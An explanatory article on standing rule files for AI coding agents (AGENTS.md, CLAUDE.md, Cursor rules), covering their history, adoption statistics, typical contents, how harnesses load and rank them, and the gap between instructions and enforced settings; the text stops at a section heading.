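# Standing rule files for coding agents: AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Cursor rules

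## What is a rule file for a coding agent?

A rule file is a text file in a software project that holds standing instructions for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change code for a developer. The usual names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and the code editor Cursor also reads a folder of such files, .cursor/rules. Developers use the file for information an agent needs every time it works on the project, such as which command runs the tests or which folders to leave alone. Writers have not settled on a term for these files. *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* (Sharma, 2026) uses "agent instruction files", while *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) uses "context files".

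A rule file sits in the project beside the licence and the contributor guidelines, and many of its sentences read like orders. Whether anything enforces them depends on how the agent works.

### The model and the harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, and the program that runs the loop is called the harness. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex CLI (from OpenAI) and Cursor are harnesses, although people also use these names for the harness and model together.

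Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a project's folder and asks it to fix a wrong date on an invoice. The harness first assembles a long text. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains general instructions that the harness's maker wrote and stays much the same from project to project. It also includes descriptions of the available tools, the contents of the rule file and the developer's request. The model takes this text as input and might output a request to read the file invoice.py. The harness reads that file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. The model may then output an edit, which the harness writes to disk, and after that a command to run the tests. The loop ends when the model outputs a message with no tool request.

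Galster and colleagues use "context" to mean the complete input to one such model call. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, and the instructions, conversation, code and tool output must all fit in it. A session is one continuous run of the agent, from when it loads its instructions to the end of the conversation.

In 2023, coding assistants completed the line a developer was typing, and the developer read each suggestion before accepting it. Now, as Sharma describes, developers hand over tasks that take hours, and some agents work for days without anyone reading each step. Developers who aren't watching can't correct the agent as it works, so they have to give it instructions beforehand.

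### Why every session needs the rules again

The rules also have to go into the context every time, because a model learns nothing lasting from the sessions in which developers use it. Cursor's *Rules* documentation page explains that language models retain no memory between completions, so text at the start of the context has to supply whatever should persist. Anthropic likewise states that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window.

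Lecture slides from UT Austin give an example of how this can waste time. On a Monday, a developer reports that students with Windows machines cannot run a build command. The agent proposes a line that gets the path of the project's folder from git, the program that keeps the project's history. The developer replies that this line is the bug, because git on those machines prints the path in a form that Python on Windows resolves to a folder that does not exist. Fixing the problem takes 40 minutes, including one wrong repair and one revert. On Wednesday, the developer starts a new session in the same project and asks for the same build command in a new assignment, and the agent writes the faulty line again.

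One sentence in a rule file would have put Monday's lesson in the agent's context on Wednesday. Anthropic similarly advises users to add to the file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when they repeat a correction from the last session.

Some harnesses now keep their own notes, so some information does survive a session. With Claude Code's auto memory feature, the agent saves corrections and preferences while it works. At the start of later sessions, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of these notes, whichever comes first. But the notes stay on one machine, so a colleague with a fresh copy of the project starts without them, as does the same developer after switching to Codex. A rule file travels with the code, which is the best reason to keep project facts there and leave personal preferences to the agent's notes.

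### A specimen

The following six lines would make a complete rule file.

```
- Run the tests before finishing.
- Use logging, not print.
- Do not edit files under generated/.
- Never push to main.
- Never touch the production database.
- Disclose AI help in the pull request.
```

Tests are small programs that check whether the main program still does what it should. The second rule is about how a program reports what it is doing. Print writes straight to the screen, while a logging library lets operators sort messages by severity and switch some of them off. Another program writes the files under generated/ and will overwrite any manual changes the next time it runs. The production database is the live one that holds the customers' data.

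The other rules depend on version control. A repository is a project's folder together with its history, and a commit is one recorded set of changes in that history, with an author, a date and a message. Developers make commits on their own machines and then push, or send, them to a shared copy, which many projects keep on the hosting site GitHub. A branch is a line of commits, and the one everyone builds on is usually called main. A contributor who should not push directly to main opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of commits into main. Other people can read, test, discuss and reject it. Developers also add a rule file to the repository in a commit, and from then on everyone who copies the repository gets the file.

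The sample file is too terse by the standards of *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026). "Run the tests" doesn't specify which tests to run, from which folder, or when. The rule on generated files names a path, but Kearns would add what to edit instead and which command then regenerates the files. Real rule files vary a good deal in how specific they are.

The format's website, AGENTS.md, asks only for ordinary Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, with no required fields or particular headings. So nothing in the example file marks the rule about the database as more serious than the rule about print, and both reach the model as sentences in a longer text. A stray print statement takes a reviewer a minute to deal with and is visible in the pull request, whereas a deleted table of customer records may be gone for good, and the code the agent hands in may show no trace of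 the deletion.

### From .cursorrules to AGENTS.md

The oldest format named here is .cursorrules. Cursor introduced it in version 0.32, in about April 2024, according to its *Changelog*. It was a single file at the root (the top folder) of a repository, for style guidelines, commonly used methods and background on what the developers were building. Version 0.45 added the .cursor/rules folder, where users could keep several rules, and Cursor said the agent would "automatically choose which rule to follow". A reply by Rie (2025) on Cursor's forum dates that version to January 2025. Cursor now calls the original file legacy and explains how to move its contents into the folder.

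GitHub Copilot got its own file, .github/copilot-instructions.md, in the autumn of 2024. The editor VS Code began including the file in chat by default with the October release (GitHub, 2024). Claude Code, which came out in February 2025, reads CLAUDE.md. A project whose contributors used all three tools therefore needed three files with much the same content.

AGENTS.md was an answer to this, though accounts of its origin differ a little. According to OpenAI (2025), it began as an internal way to give Codex a predictable place to find a project's conventions, build steps and testing requirements, and then spread. The format's website credits a joint effort by OpenAI Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory. Galster and colleagues date its adoption in Codex to May 2025 and the published specification to August, which fits OpenAI's account somewhat better, though the two accounts are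 compatible. Competing tools adopted it quickly. GitHub announced support on 28 August in *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), and the same agent also accepted CLAUDE.md and Google's equivalent, GEMINI.md.

OpenAI no longer controls the format. On 9 December 2025 the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its formation, with AGENTS.md as one of its first projects. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block founded it, and it operates under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after the Linux kernel. In October 2026 the foundation still listed AGENTS.md among its projects, and it has published Kearns's guide to writing the file.

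Anthropic helped found the body that maintains AGENTS.md, but its own agent did not read the file for another nine months. In the meantime, developers wrote CLAUDE.md files that did little more than point the agent to an AGENTS.md. Galster and colleagues counted 301 such references in repositories they examined in February 2026. Claude Code added direct support in version 2.1.277, according to an announcement that Sarajčić (2026) quotes in *I don't want AGENTS.md* and dates to 18 September 2026. By default, Claude Code uses AGENTS.md only where it finds no project CLAUDE.md, but a setting makes it read both.

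Sarajčić complains that agents that plan, write code and review the result should not all receive the same instructions, since a rule that helps one may hamper another. He also complains that the tools share a filename but little else, because each harness still finds, combines and interprets the files in its own way. The second complaint is hard to dispute. According to the format's website, the AGENTS.md closest to the edited file takes precedence when instructions conflict. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads every AGENTS.md from the working folder upwards, and the model may follow either of two contradictory instructions.

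### How many projects have one

Sharma searched GitHub's public code on 27 November 2026 and found 1.4 million files named AGENTS.md. There were about 20,000 in August 2025, so the number grew 70-fold in fifteen months, or by about a third each month on average.

The starting point is uncertain because it comes from archived copies of the format's website, which quoted "over 20k" without change from 18 August to 2 December 2025 and "over 60k" from January 2026 onward. Sharma ran the search directly only in September and November 2026. The monthly rate is therefore an average across a handful of readings, and early growth may have been less even than it suggests, but the order of magnitude is not in doubt.

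The file count also overstates the number of projects, because a large repository may keep one AGENTS.md for each of its parts. OpenAI's main repository at one time held 88. Sharma ran a second search for files at the root, where a repository can have only one, and found 719,000. This is the better count of repositories, and it is about half the headline figure. The website's claim of 60,000 "projects", which OpenAI repeated in December 2025, comes from a search that counts files, so the true number of projects at that time was presumably lower.

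AGENTS.md, the shared format, has not displaced the older CLAUDE.md. Sharma found 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files in November, up 57% since September, while the number of AGENTS.md files rose 46%. Only slightly more repositories have a CLAUDE.md than an AGENTS.md. Many have both, so the two repository counts can't be added together.

Totals for all of GitHub include many small and personal projects. To see what prominent ones do, Sharma looked at the 100 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and found a rule file in 52 of them, up from 47 in September. VS Code was the first to add one, in November 2024. By the end of 2025, 21 had one, and the other 31, including the Linux kernel, followed during 2026. Of the 52 projects, 46 use AGENTS.md, 23 use CLAUDE.md and 11 use Copilot's file, and many of them use more than one. But at the end of September 2026, the root AGENTS.md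 was deleted from the repository of Codex, the tool for which OpenAI devised the format, along with the rest of the repository's local guidance for agents.

Famous projects are not typical either. In February 2026, Galster and colleagues found configuration for coding agents of any kind in 2,853 of 32,564 established open-source projects, or about 9%. Each project had at least two contributors, a licence, recent activity and signs of ordinary engineering practice. The gap between the 9% and Sharma's 52% reflects both nine months of fast growth and the difference between established and famous projects, but it is unclear how much each contributes.

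A count of rule files shows that people, and sometimes agents, chose to commit them. In 52 prominent projects, Sharma attributes 393 of the 2,573 commits that touch rule files to AI, based on agent accounts and declared co-authors, so the AI share is at least 15%. A single project accounts for 101 of those 393 commits, but even without it the share rose from 6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% in October and November 2026. The count does not show that the text is up to date, that anyone runs an agent in the project, or that an agent running there follows the rules. There is some evidence that people do run agents in these projects. Galster and colleagues found commits signed by an AI tool in 72% of their 2,853 repositories. Since not every tool signs its commits, agents probably read most of these files.

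### Text for the model and settings for the harness

A rule file is only one way to configure an agent. Galster and colleagues reviewed the documentation of Claude Code, Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Gemini and identified eight configuration mechanisms that a project can keep in its repository. The repository counts below are theirs.

| Mechanism | What it is | Repositories (of 2,853) | Who or what acts on it |
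|---|---|---|---|
| Context files | Markdown loaded into the context, e.g., AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | 2,586 | The model reads it |
| Settings | Configuration of the tool for this project | 290 | The harness applies it |
| Rules | System-level instructions, e.g., in .cursor/rules | 238 | The model reads them |
| Commands | Shortcuts for stored prompts | 169 | The model reads the prompt when a user calls it |
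| Skills | Reusable knowledge and workflows, loaded on demand | 158 | The model reads them; some include scripts |
| Subagents | Specialised agents with a context of their own | 131 | A separate model run reads the instructions |
| MCP servers | Connections to outside tools and data | 75 | The harness makes the connection |
| Hooks | Scripts tied to fixed points in the agent's work | 42 | The harness runs them |

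Context files and Cursor-style rules are both rule files. Of the 2,853 repositories, 2,702 (95%) have at least one of the two, and 122 have both. Even skills, which can include executable scripts, are mostly prose. Of the 601 skills in the sample, 86% consisted only of the instruction file.

The last column matters most for enforcement. A rule such as "never push to main" in AGENTS.md goes into the context with everything else, and the model's next output may or may not follow it. If that output is a command to push to main, nothing in the rule file stops the harness from running it. A project can also list the command as denied in Claude Code's settings. The harness then checks each command the model requests against the list and refuses any match. A hook goes further, because it lets the project run its own script before a tool call and block the call based on the result.

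Anthropic says the client (the harness) enforces settings "regardless of what Claude decides to do", while CLAUDE.md shapes behaviour and is "not a hard enforcement layer". Sharma, an outside researcher, makes the same point about rule files in general. Kearns, writing for the foundation that maintains AGENTS.md, warns against using the file in place of access controls or automated checks.

Few projects in the sample used the enforcing mechanisms by February 2026. Only 42 repositories used hooks, compared with 2,586 that had a context file. Other projects may have enforced rules in ways that leave no file for this kind of search to find. For example, a project can set GitHub to refuse direct pushes to main from both people and agents, or keep the production password off the machine where the agent runs. Many of the settings files that do exist only adjust the tool and don't restrict anything.

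## What do people write in rule files?

Most rule files cover how to test and build the project and how its code is structured. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 GitHub repositories to which coding agents had already contributed. The set contained 922 CLAUDE.md files, 694 AGENTS.md files and 687 Copilot instruction files. The study measured length and edit history for the whole set, but examined content only in a random sample of 332 files. Two readers independently marked which of 16 types of instruction each sampled file contained. They agreed on 80% of the labels, and a third reader settled the rest.

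Instructions on testing appeared in 75.9% of the sampled files. Implementation details, including coding style, appeared in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1%, development process (such as how to write a commit message) in 65.1%, and commands for building and running the program in 63.0%. Security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. Each figure is the share of files that mention the topic at all, so a file with one sentence about tests counts the same as one with three pages.

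### How common are security rules?

The 14.8% figure for security looks worryingly low, because some of an agent's most serious mistakes are security mistakes. Other studies put the share anywhere from 2% to 34%, mostly because they count different things. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits 325 files from 83 projects into 7,310 single rules. All the projects had declared that AI did all or most of the coding, and about half had a single contributor. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025) covers Cursor rules in 401 repositories with an average of about 7,000 stars. Jiang and Nam worked out the categories by hand, then had a language model label every line. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) labels passages in 65 Cursor files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction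 Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest set, sorting the sections of 3,387 files by topic.

| Study | Material | Share about security |
|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 332 files in three formats | 14.8% of files |
| Shanto and colleagues | 3,387 files in four formats | 29.9% of files (average of the formats) |
| Jiang and Nam | Cursor rules in 401 repositories | 34% of repositories, 2% of lines |
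| Cai and colleagues | 7,310 rules from 83 projects | 4.0% of rules |
| Sun and colleagues | 65 Cursor files | 4.2% of labelled passages |

The share of repositories that mention security is much higher than the share of lines because many projects have a line or two about it in a long file. This doesn't explain the gap between 14.8% and 29.9%, since both are shares of files. Shanto and colleagues used later copies of the files, a different sample and differently worded categories, so it is hard to tell whether security rules have become more common.

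Most of the security rules these studies quote are about the code the agent writes. Cai and colleagues give the example "Use parameterized queries, never concatenate SQL", which stops attackers from running their own database commands through a form on a website. Such a rule doesn't govern whether the agent itself may access the database. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out that a team without security rules in its file may rely on human reviewers or security scanners instead.

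### What the rules look like

**Facts about the project** take up the most space. In the repositories Jiang and Nam studied, 26% of all lines in the rule files describe the project's purpose, architecture or components. Brightroom's CLAUDE.md, for example, introduces the project as an image editing library for iOS. Some facts would be hard to work out from the code. One project's Cursor rules include "No need for 'postcss-import' or 'autoprefixer' anymore", which tells the agent to leave out two add-ons that the project no longer needs but that the model probably learned to use from older code.

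Commands are often more useful with a note attached. The AGENTS.md of a project called Compass lists the command `yarn test:core` with a note that it takes about two seconds and an instruction never to cancel it. Without the note, an agent that saw no output for a moment might stop the tests and assume they had failed.

**Style conventions** settle choices that have little effect on what the program does. For example, "Use UPPER_SNAKE_CASE for constants" means that a fixed value should have a name like MAX_USERS. Other conventions state a preference between two ways of building the same thing, such as functional components over class components in a web page.

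**Workflow steps** put actions in order. In one repository, contributors must run the formatter, the type checker and the tests before they push. A company's rule file has a procedure that the agent can't finish alone. The agent writes a placeholder number for a new experiment, then asks the developer to run a command that replaces it with a real one.

**Prohibitions** fall under "do and don't" rules, the most common category, which Shanto and colleagues found in 81.2% of files, averaged over the four formats. These rules vary widely in how specific they are. "DO NOT write complicated and confusing code", which Sun and colleagues quote, is advice that almost no one would dispute, and it gives the agent little to act on. "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful", from Jiang and Nam's collection, forbids a single command, which the rule goes on to reserve for the developer.

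Restraint rules ask the agent to refuse, stop or hand over to a person. The rule about test-teardown is one, as are "never push to main" and "never touch the production database" in the sample file. None of these studies counts restraint rules separately. They class some as prohibitions and others under workflow or the agent's behaviour, so their share of all rules is unknown.

**Instructions about the agent's own conduct** have no real equivalent in documentation for people. Many files open by giving the agent a role, as in "You are an expert in TypeScript, Node.js, React, and Tailwind". Others tell it to ask questions when a request is unclear, or to answer in Chinese. Half of the repositories Jiang and Nam studied have such instructions, though the instructions make up only 8% of the lines. Cai and colleagues put them at 11.5% of rules.

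### Rules inside a large company

Public repositories don't include the private code that most professional developers work on. For *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) gathered 91 rule files, each from a different project, at a global technology company in July 2025. The researchers all work at Google but don't name the company the files came from. Two of them labelled 15 files by hand, and a language model then labelled the rest. In a check on five files, 94% of the model's labels were correct, and it applied 91% of the labels it should have.

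They grouped the rules into 15 behaviours under four expectations:

- *Adhere to standards and processes* covers the company's best practices and each project's own conventions.
- *Ensure code quality and reliability* covers style, readable code and robust software.
- *Solve problems effectively* has six behaviours, among them learning about the project before acting, working in small steps, checking one's own work and staying within the task.
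- *Collaborate with the user* covers clear communication, asking for help, agreeing on a plan and learning from feedback.

Ten of the 15 behaviours, those under the last two expectations, are about how the agent does its work. One rule is to make the smallest possible code change, then run tests before doing anything else. Another is never to begin a message with "Great" or "Certainly". A third is to challenge a poor request and propose something better. The study gives no frequencies, so it can't show whether company engineers write more of these rules than open-source developers do.

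Several of the company's rules leave a judgement to the agent. Under one rule, the agent should offer two to four suggested answers whenever it asks the user a question, but avoid asking if its tools could supply the answer. Under another, it should infer what a test should do from the test's name if the user gives no description. Engineers want the agent to stop when it is unsure and to carry on when it can reasonably guess. Dong and colleagues describe this as a tension between control and autonomy. Some of these rules are also hard to check, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the agent should have asked.

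### How the files get written

People rarely sit down and write a whole rule file themselves. Cai and colleagues sent a survey to developers who had committed changes to rule files, and got 99 usable answers from 2,140 delivered invitations. Respondents could choose more than one method:

| How they create rules | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Generate rules with AI, then refine them | 71.72% |
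| Add a rule when the AI makes a mistake | 48.48% |
| Copy from another project or a template and adapt | 38.38% |
| Write from scratch | 35.35% |

With a response rate under 5%, these figures may reflect enthusiasts more than developers in general. Still, commit histories are consistent with rule files being added ready-made. Sun and colleagues examined 12,110 .cursorrules files, the older Cursor format. About 41% of those they could date appeared within a day of the repository's creation, before developers had much experience with the project to record. Of the commits that added such a file, 61% touched more than ten files, and only 15% added the rule file alone. A starter template or an agent setting up the whole project at once could produce this pattern.

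A generated draft can look complete and still miss what the developers wanted. Shanto and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini draft rule files from a short summary of each repository and three example files. They compared 278 parts of the drafts with what the developers had written. Only 19.4% kept the full intent, while 61.2% kept some of it and 19.4% lacked the expected content. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model. A current agent can read the entire repository before writing, so it would presumably do better, but it still couldn't find a decision that the team made in a meeting and never wrote down.

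The survey also asked developers how important each category of rule was, and their ratings had little relation to how common the categories are in the files. System architecture was rated highest, at 4.25 out of 5, but accounts for only 2.7% of the rules in Cai and colleagues' projects. Workflow conventions are the largest category, at 9.3% of rules, but their importance rating is in the lowest quarter. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers add rules about format and workflow because mistakes there annoy them every day, whereas architecture is harder to put into short instructions. The low count for architecture may also not be a sign of neglect, since one architectural rule can cover a whole project, while every command and naming convention needs its own line.

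### Why people change the rules

In the survey, 77.78% of respondents chose correcting the AI's errors as a reason they change existing rules. Corrections were much rarer in the same study's commit histories, making up only 6.35% of the changes whose reason Cai and colleagues could establish. Of those changes, 29.17% extended the rules to new parts of the project or new features of the tool, and 26.59% supplied more background.

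Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to negativity bias, the tendency to remember bad experiences better than neutral ones. That is plausible, because an hour lost to a faulty edit is more memorable than a routine update. The two figures also measure different things. The survey counts people, each of whom could tick several reasons, while the histories count changes. A developer who makes one correction and nine routine additions in a month could name correction as a main reason, even though it accounts for only 10% of their changes.

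The method for reading the histories probably misses many corrections as well. The researchers began with 1,540 changes and kept the 504 for which three language models all found clear evidence of a reason. The evidence could be a commit message that described the change, or a match between the rule and other files in the same commit. If an agent edited a file under generated/, the developer might add "Do not edit files under generated/" with the commit message "update rules". The repository would have no record of the session in which the mistake happened, so this change would most likely be excluded as unclear. A new rule that names a folder, committed together with that folder, would easily be kept and counted as an expansion or as background. Even among the 32 corrections the researchers did identify, 22 added a new rule and only 7 reworded an old one.

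Shanto and colleagues looked at what had happened in the repository shortly before each change. For Copilot's instruction files, 48.2% of changes came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or drawn heavy review. This suggests that more than 6% of changes are corrections, at least among Copilot users. However, in a repository where agents open many pull requests, one will often have gone badly in the two weeks before a change by coincidence. For AGENTS.md, just over half the changes had neither a recent failure before them nor a code change alongside.

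### How the files grow

Whether developers maintain a rule file depends a lot on the kind of project. In the repositories that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied, 67% of CLAUDE.md files had changed in more than one commit, as had about 60% of AGENTS.md and Copilot files. The edits often came in bursts, and the median time between them was about a day for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md and almost three days for Copilot's file. But 67% of the .cursorrules files that Sun and colleagues collected never changed after they were first committed. Most of the repositories containing those files had a single contributor, and half had 29 commits or fewer. The projects in Cai and colleagues' study were also small, and only 117 of their 325 rule files had ever changed.

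When people do edit these files, they mostly add text. A typical commit to a CLAUDE.md adds 57 words, while the median deletion is under 15 words in all three formats. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also read 100 randomly chosen edits and found that 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and 19 removed some; a few did more than one of these. The median file had reached 485 words for CLAUDE.md, 535 for Copilot's file and 336 for AGENTS.md. Collections of Cursor rules can be far longer, and the longest that Jiang and Nam found had 11,076 lines.

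Security rules may be an exception to this growth. Cai and colleagues found that developers rarely changed them in the projects they studied, and that about 62% of the roughly 21 changes were deletions. They suspect that developers give up on vague security advice and turn to scanning tools. But the sample is small, and Shanto and colleagues found the opposite in a larger set, with 116 security headings added and 18 removed.

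Long files that grow by additions can contradict themselves. Sun and colleagues found one that specified camelCase for component names and later PascalCase, with AuthWizard as the example both times. Contradictions can also arise between files. Shanto and colleagues found that, in the more popular half of their sample, 42% of the repositories with a rule file had rule files in more than one format. They compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository, and 62 pairs gave guidance that could lead agents to act differently. In the location-tracking project Dawarich, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires a rival tool, Biome. Claude Code reads only CLAUDE.md by default when both exist, so two contributors with different agents could reformat each other's code.

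It is less clear that the files are hard to read. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues scored them with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses only the length of sentences and words:

```
score = 206.835 - 1.015 × (words per sentence) - 84.6 × (syllables per word)
```

Higher scores mean easier text. The median was 42 for CLAUDE.md and 44 for Copilot's file, which both count as "difficult", and 51 for AGENTS.md, which counts as "fairly difficult". But when one of the researchers rated 100 files by eye, the ratings correlated only weakly with the scores (0.19). Files full of short commands scored as easy, and detailed accounts of a system's architecture scored as hard, although an experienced developer might find the detailed accounts more helpful. For example, "Run the tests before finishing" is vague but scores about 66, which counts as plain English.

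Agents now help maintain rule files. Sharma's count of AI commits probably understates how much of the text they write, because a rule that a developer generates with AI and commits under their own name counts as human-written. Some files include instructions for agents to edit them, such as "AI agents should update this file whenever they learn something new", which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues quote from an AGENTS.md. At the company that Dong and colleagues studied, one project required the agent to record lessons in a separate file after every task or error. Recording lessons saves people from repeating corrections, but a wrong lesson can carry over to every later session unless a reviewer catches it.

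### Does the code change when a rule does?

Cai and colleagues tested whether projects complied better with a rule after someone added or changed it. They excluded deleted rules and any rule that a simple script could not in principle check, which left out most advice on design or behaviour. A language model judged compliance in up to five commits before each change and up to five after it, skipping commits to which the rule did not apply. Compliance, averaged per rule across the remaining 160 rules, rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. The commits could be written by either agents or people.

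The rise was largest for rules about dependencies, the outside packages a program needs, where compliance went from 33% to 98%. Compliance with such a rule can rise sharply even if no agent reads the file. Suppose a team switches from the package manager npm to pnpm, and the commit that converts the project also changes the rule file to say "use pnpm". Earlier commits break the new rule because it didn't exist yet, and later ones follow it because the whole project now runs on pnpm.

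The timing fits this explanation for at least some of the rules. Compliance was highest, at 76%, in the commit that changed the rule, and the agent may not have had the new text in its context when it wrote that code. Four or five commits later, compliance had fallen to about 65%. The study had no comparison group of similar projects that left their rules alone, and it didn't check whether the rule was in the context when an agent made a later change. Cai and colleagues say that they meant to observe a trend, not to establish a cause, and that people may have fixed the code by hand.

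Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues avoided one of these problems by counting only commits that agents had written. They tracked one rule, to indent code by four spaces, in two projects that added it partway through development. In rsyslog, whose developers used Claude Code, the share of relevant lines that broke the rule fell from 61% before it was added to 11% afterwards. In a project that used Copilot, the share fell from 20% to 8%. The drops are large, and indentation is easy to check by script. But an agent tends to copy the indentation of the code around its edits, so the result depends partly on which files it worked on in each period, and developers may have moved to a newer model in between.

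## How does a rule get from the file to the model?

A rule can affect an agent only while its text is in the context window, and committing the rule file doesn't guarantee that. A loaded rule is one whose text is in the context window when the agent acts.

Suppose the sample file's line "Do not edit files under generated/" is in the AGENTS.md at the root of an online shop's repository, and a developer starts an agent in the subfolder services/payments. For the line to reach the model, the harness has to recognise the filename, search the right folder, combine the text with any other rule files and put the result into the model's input. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot each do this differently, and the line can be dropped at any step.

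### Finding the file

The harness determines which rule files are loaded, whichever model it runs. Microsoft notes in *Use custom instructions in VS Code* that choosing a Claude model in a Copilot session doesn't switch to the Claude harness. The session still looks for Copilot's own file or AGENTS.md, so a rule that exists only in CLAUDE.md may never reach the Claude model.

The table below draws on Anthropic's and Cursor's documentation, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, and GitHub's guide to Copilot CLI, the terminal version of Copilot. The symbol ~ means the user's home folder.

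| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is none; .claude/rules/ | AGENTS.override.md, or AGENTS.md if there is none | .cursor/rules/, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md | .github/copilot-instructions.md, .github/instructions/, AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md |
| Personal files | ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md | ~/.codex/AGENTS.md | User rules in the settings, ~/.cursor/rules | ~/.copilot/copilot-instructions.md |
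| Folders searched at the start | The working folder and every folder above it | The repository's root down to the working folder | The project's root | The root, the working folder and those in between |
| Deeper folders | Load when the agent opens a file there | The model has to look for itself | Load when the agent works on files there | Load when the agent works on a file there |
| Size | Skips a file over 4 MiB | 32 KiB for all files together, by default | Advice to stay under 500 lines | No limit given |

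Claude Code and Codex would both normally find the AGENTS.md at the root of the shop's repository. Codex starts its search at that root, but Claude Code also searches the folders above it, up to the top of the disk. If the developer keeps all projects in one folder and has put a CLAUDE.md there, Claude Code loads that file in every project. Because it has found a CLAUDE.md, it skips the shop's AGENTS.md by default.

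Anthropic notes that a private CLAUDE.local.md, which developers usually keep out of version control, has the same effect. Two colleagues can therefore have identical copies of the repository while only one of their agents has the rule about generated/ in its context. Changing the "Project instructions" setting so that Claude Code reads both files fixes this.

Which rules load also depends on the folder where the developer starts the agent. If the developer starts at the root and services/payments has its own AGENTS.md, Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI can add that file once the agent works in that folder. Codex builds its instructions once, at startup, and doesn't look for files below the working folder. A change to its source code, *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)*, adds an instruction for the model to check deeper folders for more AGENTS.md files. Those files then load only if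 the model opens them, and agents rarely open policy files without prompting.

### When the files disagree

A company's instructions might require the package manager pnpm while a developer's personal instructions specify npm. Vendors differ on which should take precedence.

Cursor ranks team rules above project rules and project rules above personal ones, so a company's rule should override a developer's. GitHub reverses this order for Copilot on its website, ranking personal instructions above the repository's and the repository's above the organisation's, so a developer whose personal instructions ask for npm should get it even if the company's ask for something else. Within the repository, GitHub ranks instructions for particular paths above copilot-instructions.md, and that file above AGENTS.md. Copilot CLI has no general order, and GitHub advises users to avoid conflicts.

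Codex places the personal file first and then the project's files from the root downwards. According to OpenAI, files closer to the working folder override earlier guidance because they appear later in the combined prompt. Claude Code joins its files in a similar order. An earlier version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gave project rules priority over personal ones because they loaded later, but the current version warns that Claude may follow either when the two conflict.

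None of these rankings removes the losing rule from the context. GitHub, for instance, sends Copilot all the relevant instructions even where it ranks them. "Precedence" here mostly describes how the model should resolve a conflict, and the model can get it wrong. Microsoft advises against relying on any universal order, and recommends deleting or narrowing one of two conflicting rules instead of adding a third.

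The harness does leave a file out in a few cases. If a folder contains both AGENTS.override.md and AGENTS.md, Codex reads only the override. OpenAI's example is a payments team that needs `make test-payments` instead of the usual test command. Even if the override contains only that line, Codex ignores everything in the AGENTS.md beside it, including any restraint rules. It still loads the files from the folders above.

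Organisation-wide rules can look stricter than they are. Cursor administrators can tick "Enforce this rule" for a team rule, which stops members from switching it off but doesn't stop an agent from breaking it. Anthropic lets companies install a managed CLAUDE.md on employees' machines. Developers can't exclude this file on its own, but it isn't loaded in sessions started with all CLAUDE.md loading turned off.

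Anthropic's example of company-wide instructions includes "Never push directly to main". Copying that line alone would not block pushes to main, because a block belongs in the settings.

### Rules that load only when needed

A long rule file takes up context in every session, even if most of it concerns code the agent won't touch. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot therefore let a project tie a rule to certain files. The author writes a pattern in the frontmatter, a short block of settings at the top of the rule file. For example, `src/api/**/*.ts` matches every TypeScript file in src/api and its subfolders. The pattern goes in the `paths` field in Claude Code, `globs` in Cursor and `applyTo` in Copilot.

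Codex selects rules by folder instead of by pattern. Rules for tests can go in tests/AGENTS.md, and Codex loads them if the session starts in that folder. Microsoft warns that opening a test file in the editor doesn't change the session's working folder.

Cursor has the most options:

| Frontmatter | When Cursor loads the rule |
|---|---|
| `alwaysApply` is true | In every chat session |
| `globs` has a pattern | When a matching file is in the context |
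| Only `description` has text | When the model judges from the description that the rule is relevant |
| None of these | When the user names the rule in the chat with an @ sign |

Cursor loads a rule with blank frontmatter only when the user names it, whereas Claude Code loads any rule without `paths` at the start of every session. Claude Code does the same if a typo makes the frontmatter unreadable. If a team moves its rules from Claude Code to Cursor, some could stop loading automatically without an error message.

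Conditional loading works well for conventions. An agent will usually read a web component before changing it, and the rule on how to write components loads with the file. Conditional loading works less well for prohibitions. Suppose the shop moves the rule about generated/ into a Claude Code rule with the pattern `generated/**`. Claude Code loads the rule when the agent reads, writes or edits a matching file with the built-in tools, or views one with a command such as `cat`. If the agent's first step in that folder is to write a new file, the model has already chosen to write it by the time the rule loads. A search-and-replace command run across the whole repository could change files in generated/ without loading the rule.

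With Cursor's relevance option, the model judges from a rule's description whether to open it. A description such as "Notes on the API client" gives the model little reason to open the rule before editing a file, even if the rule forbids that edit. A short prohibition takes up so little space that a project might as well load it in every session.

### Where the text goes

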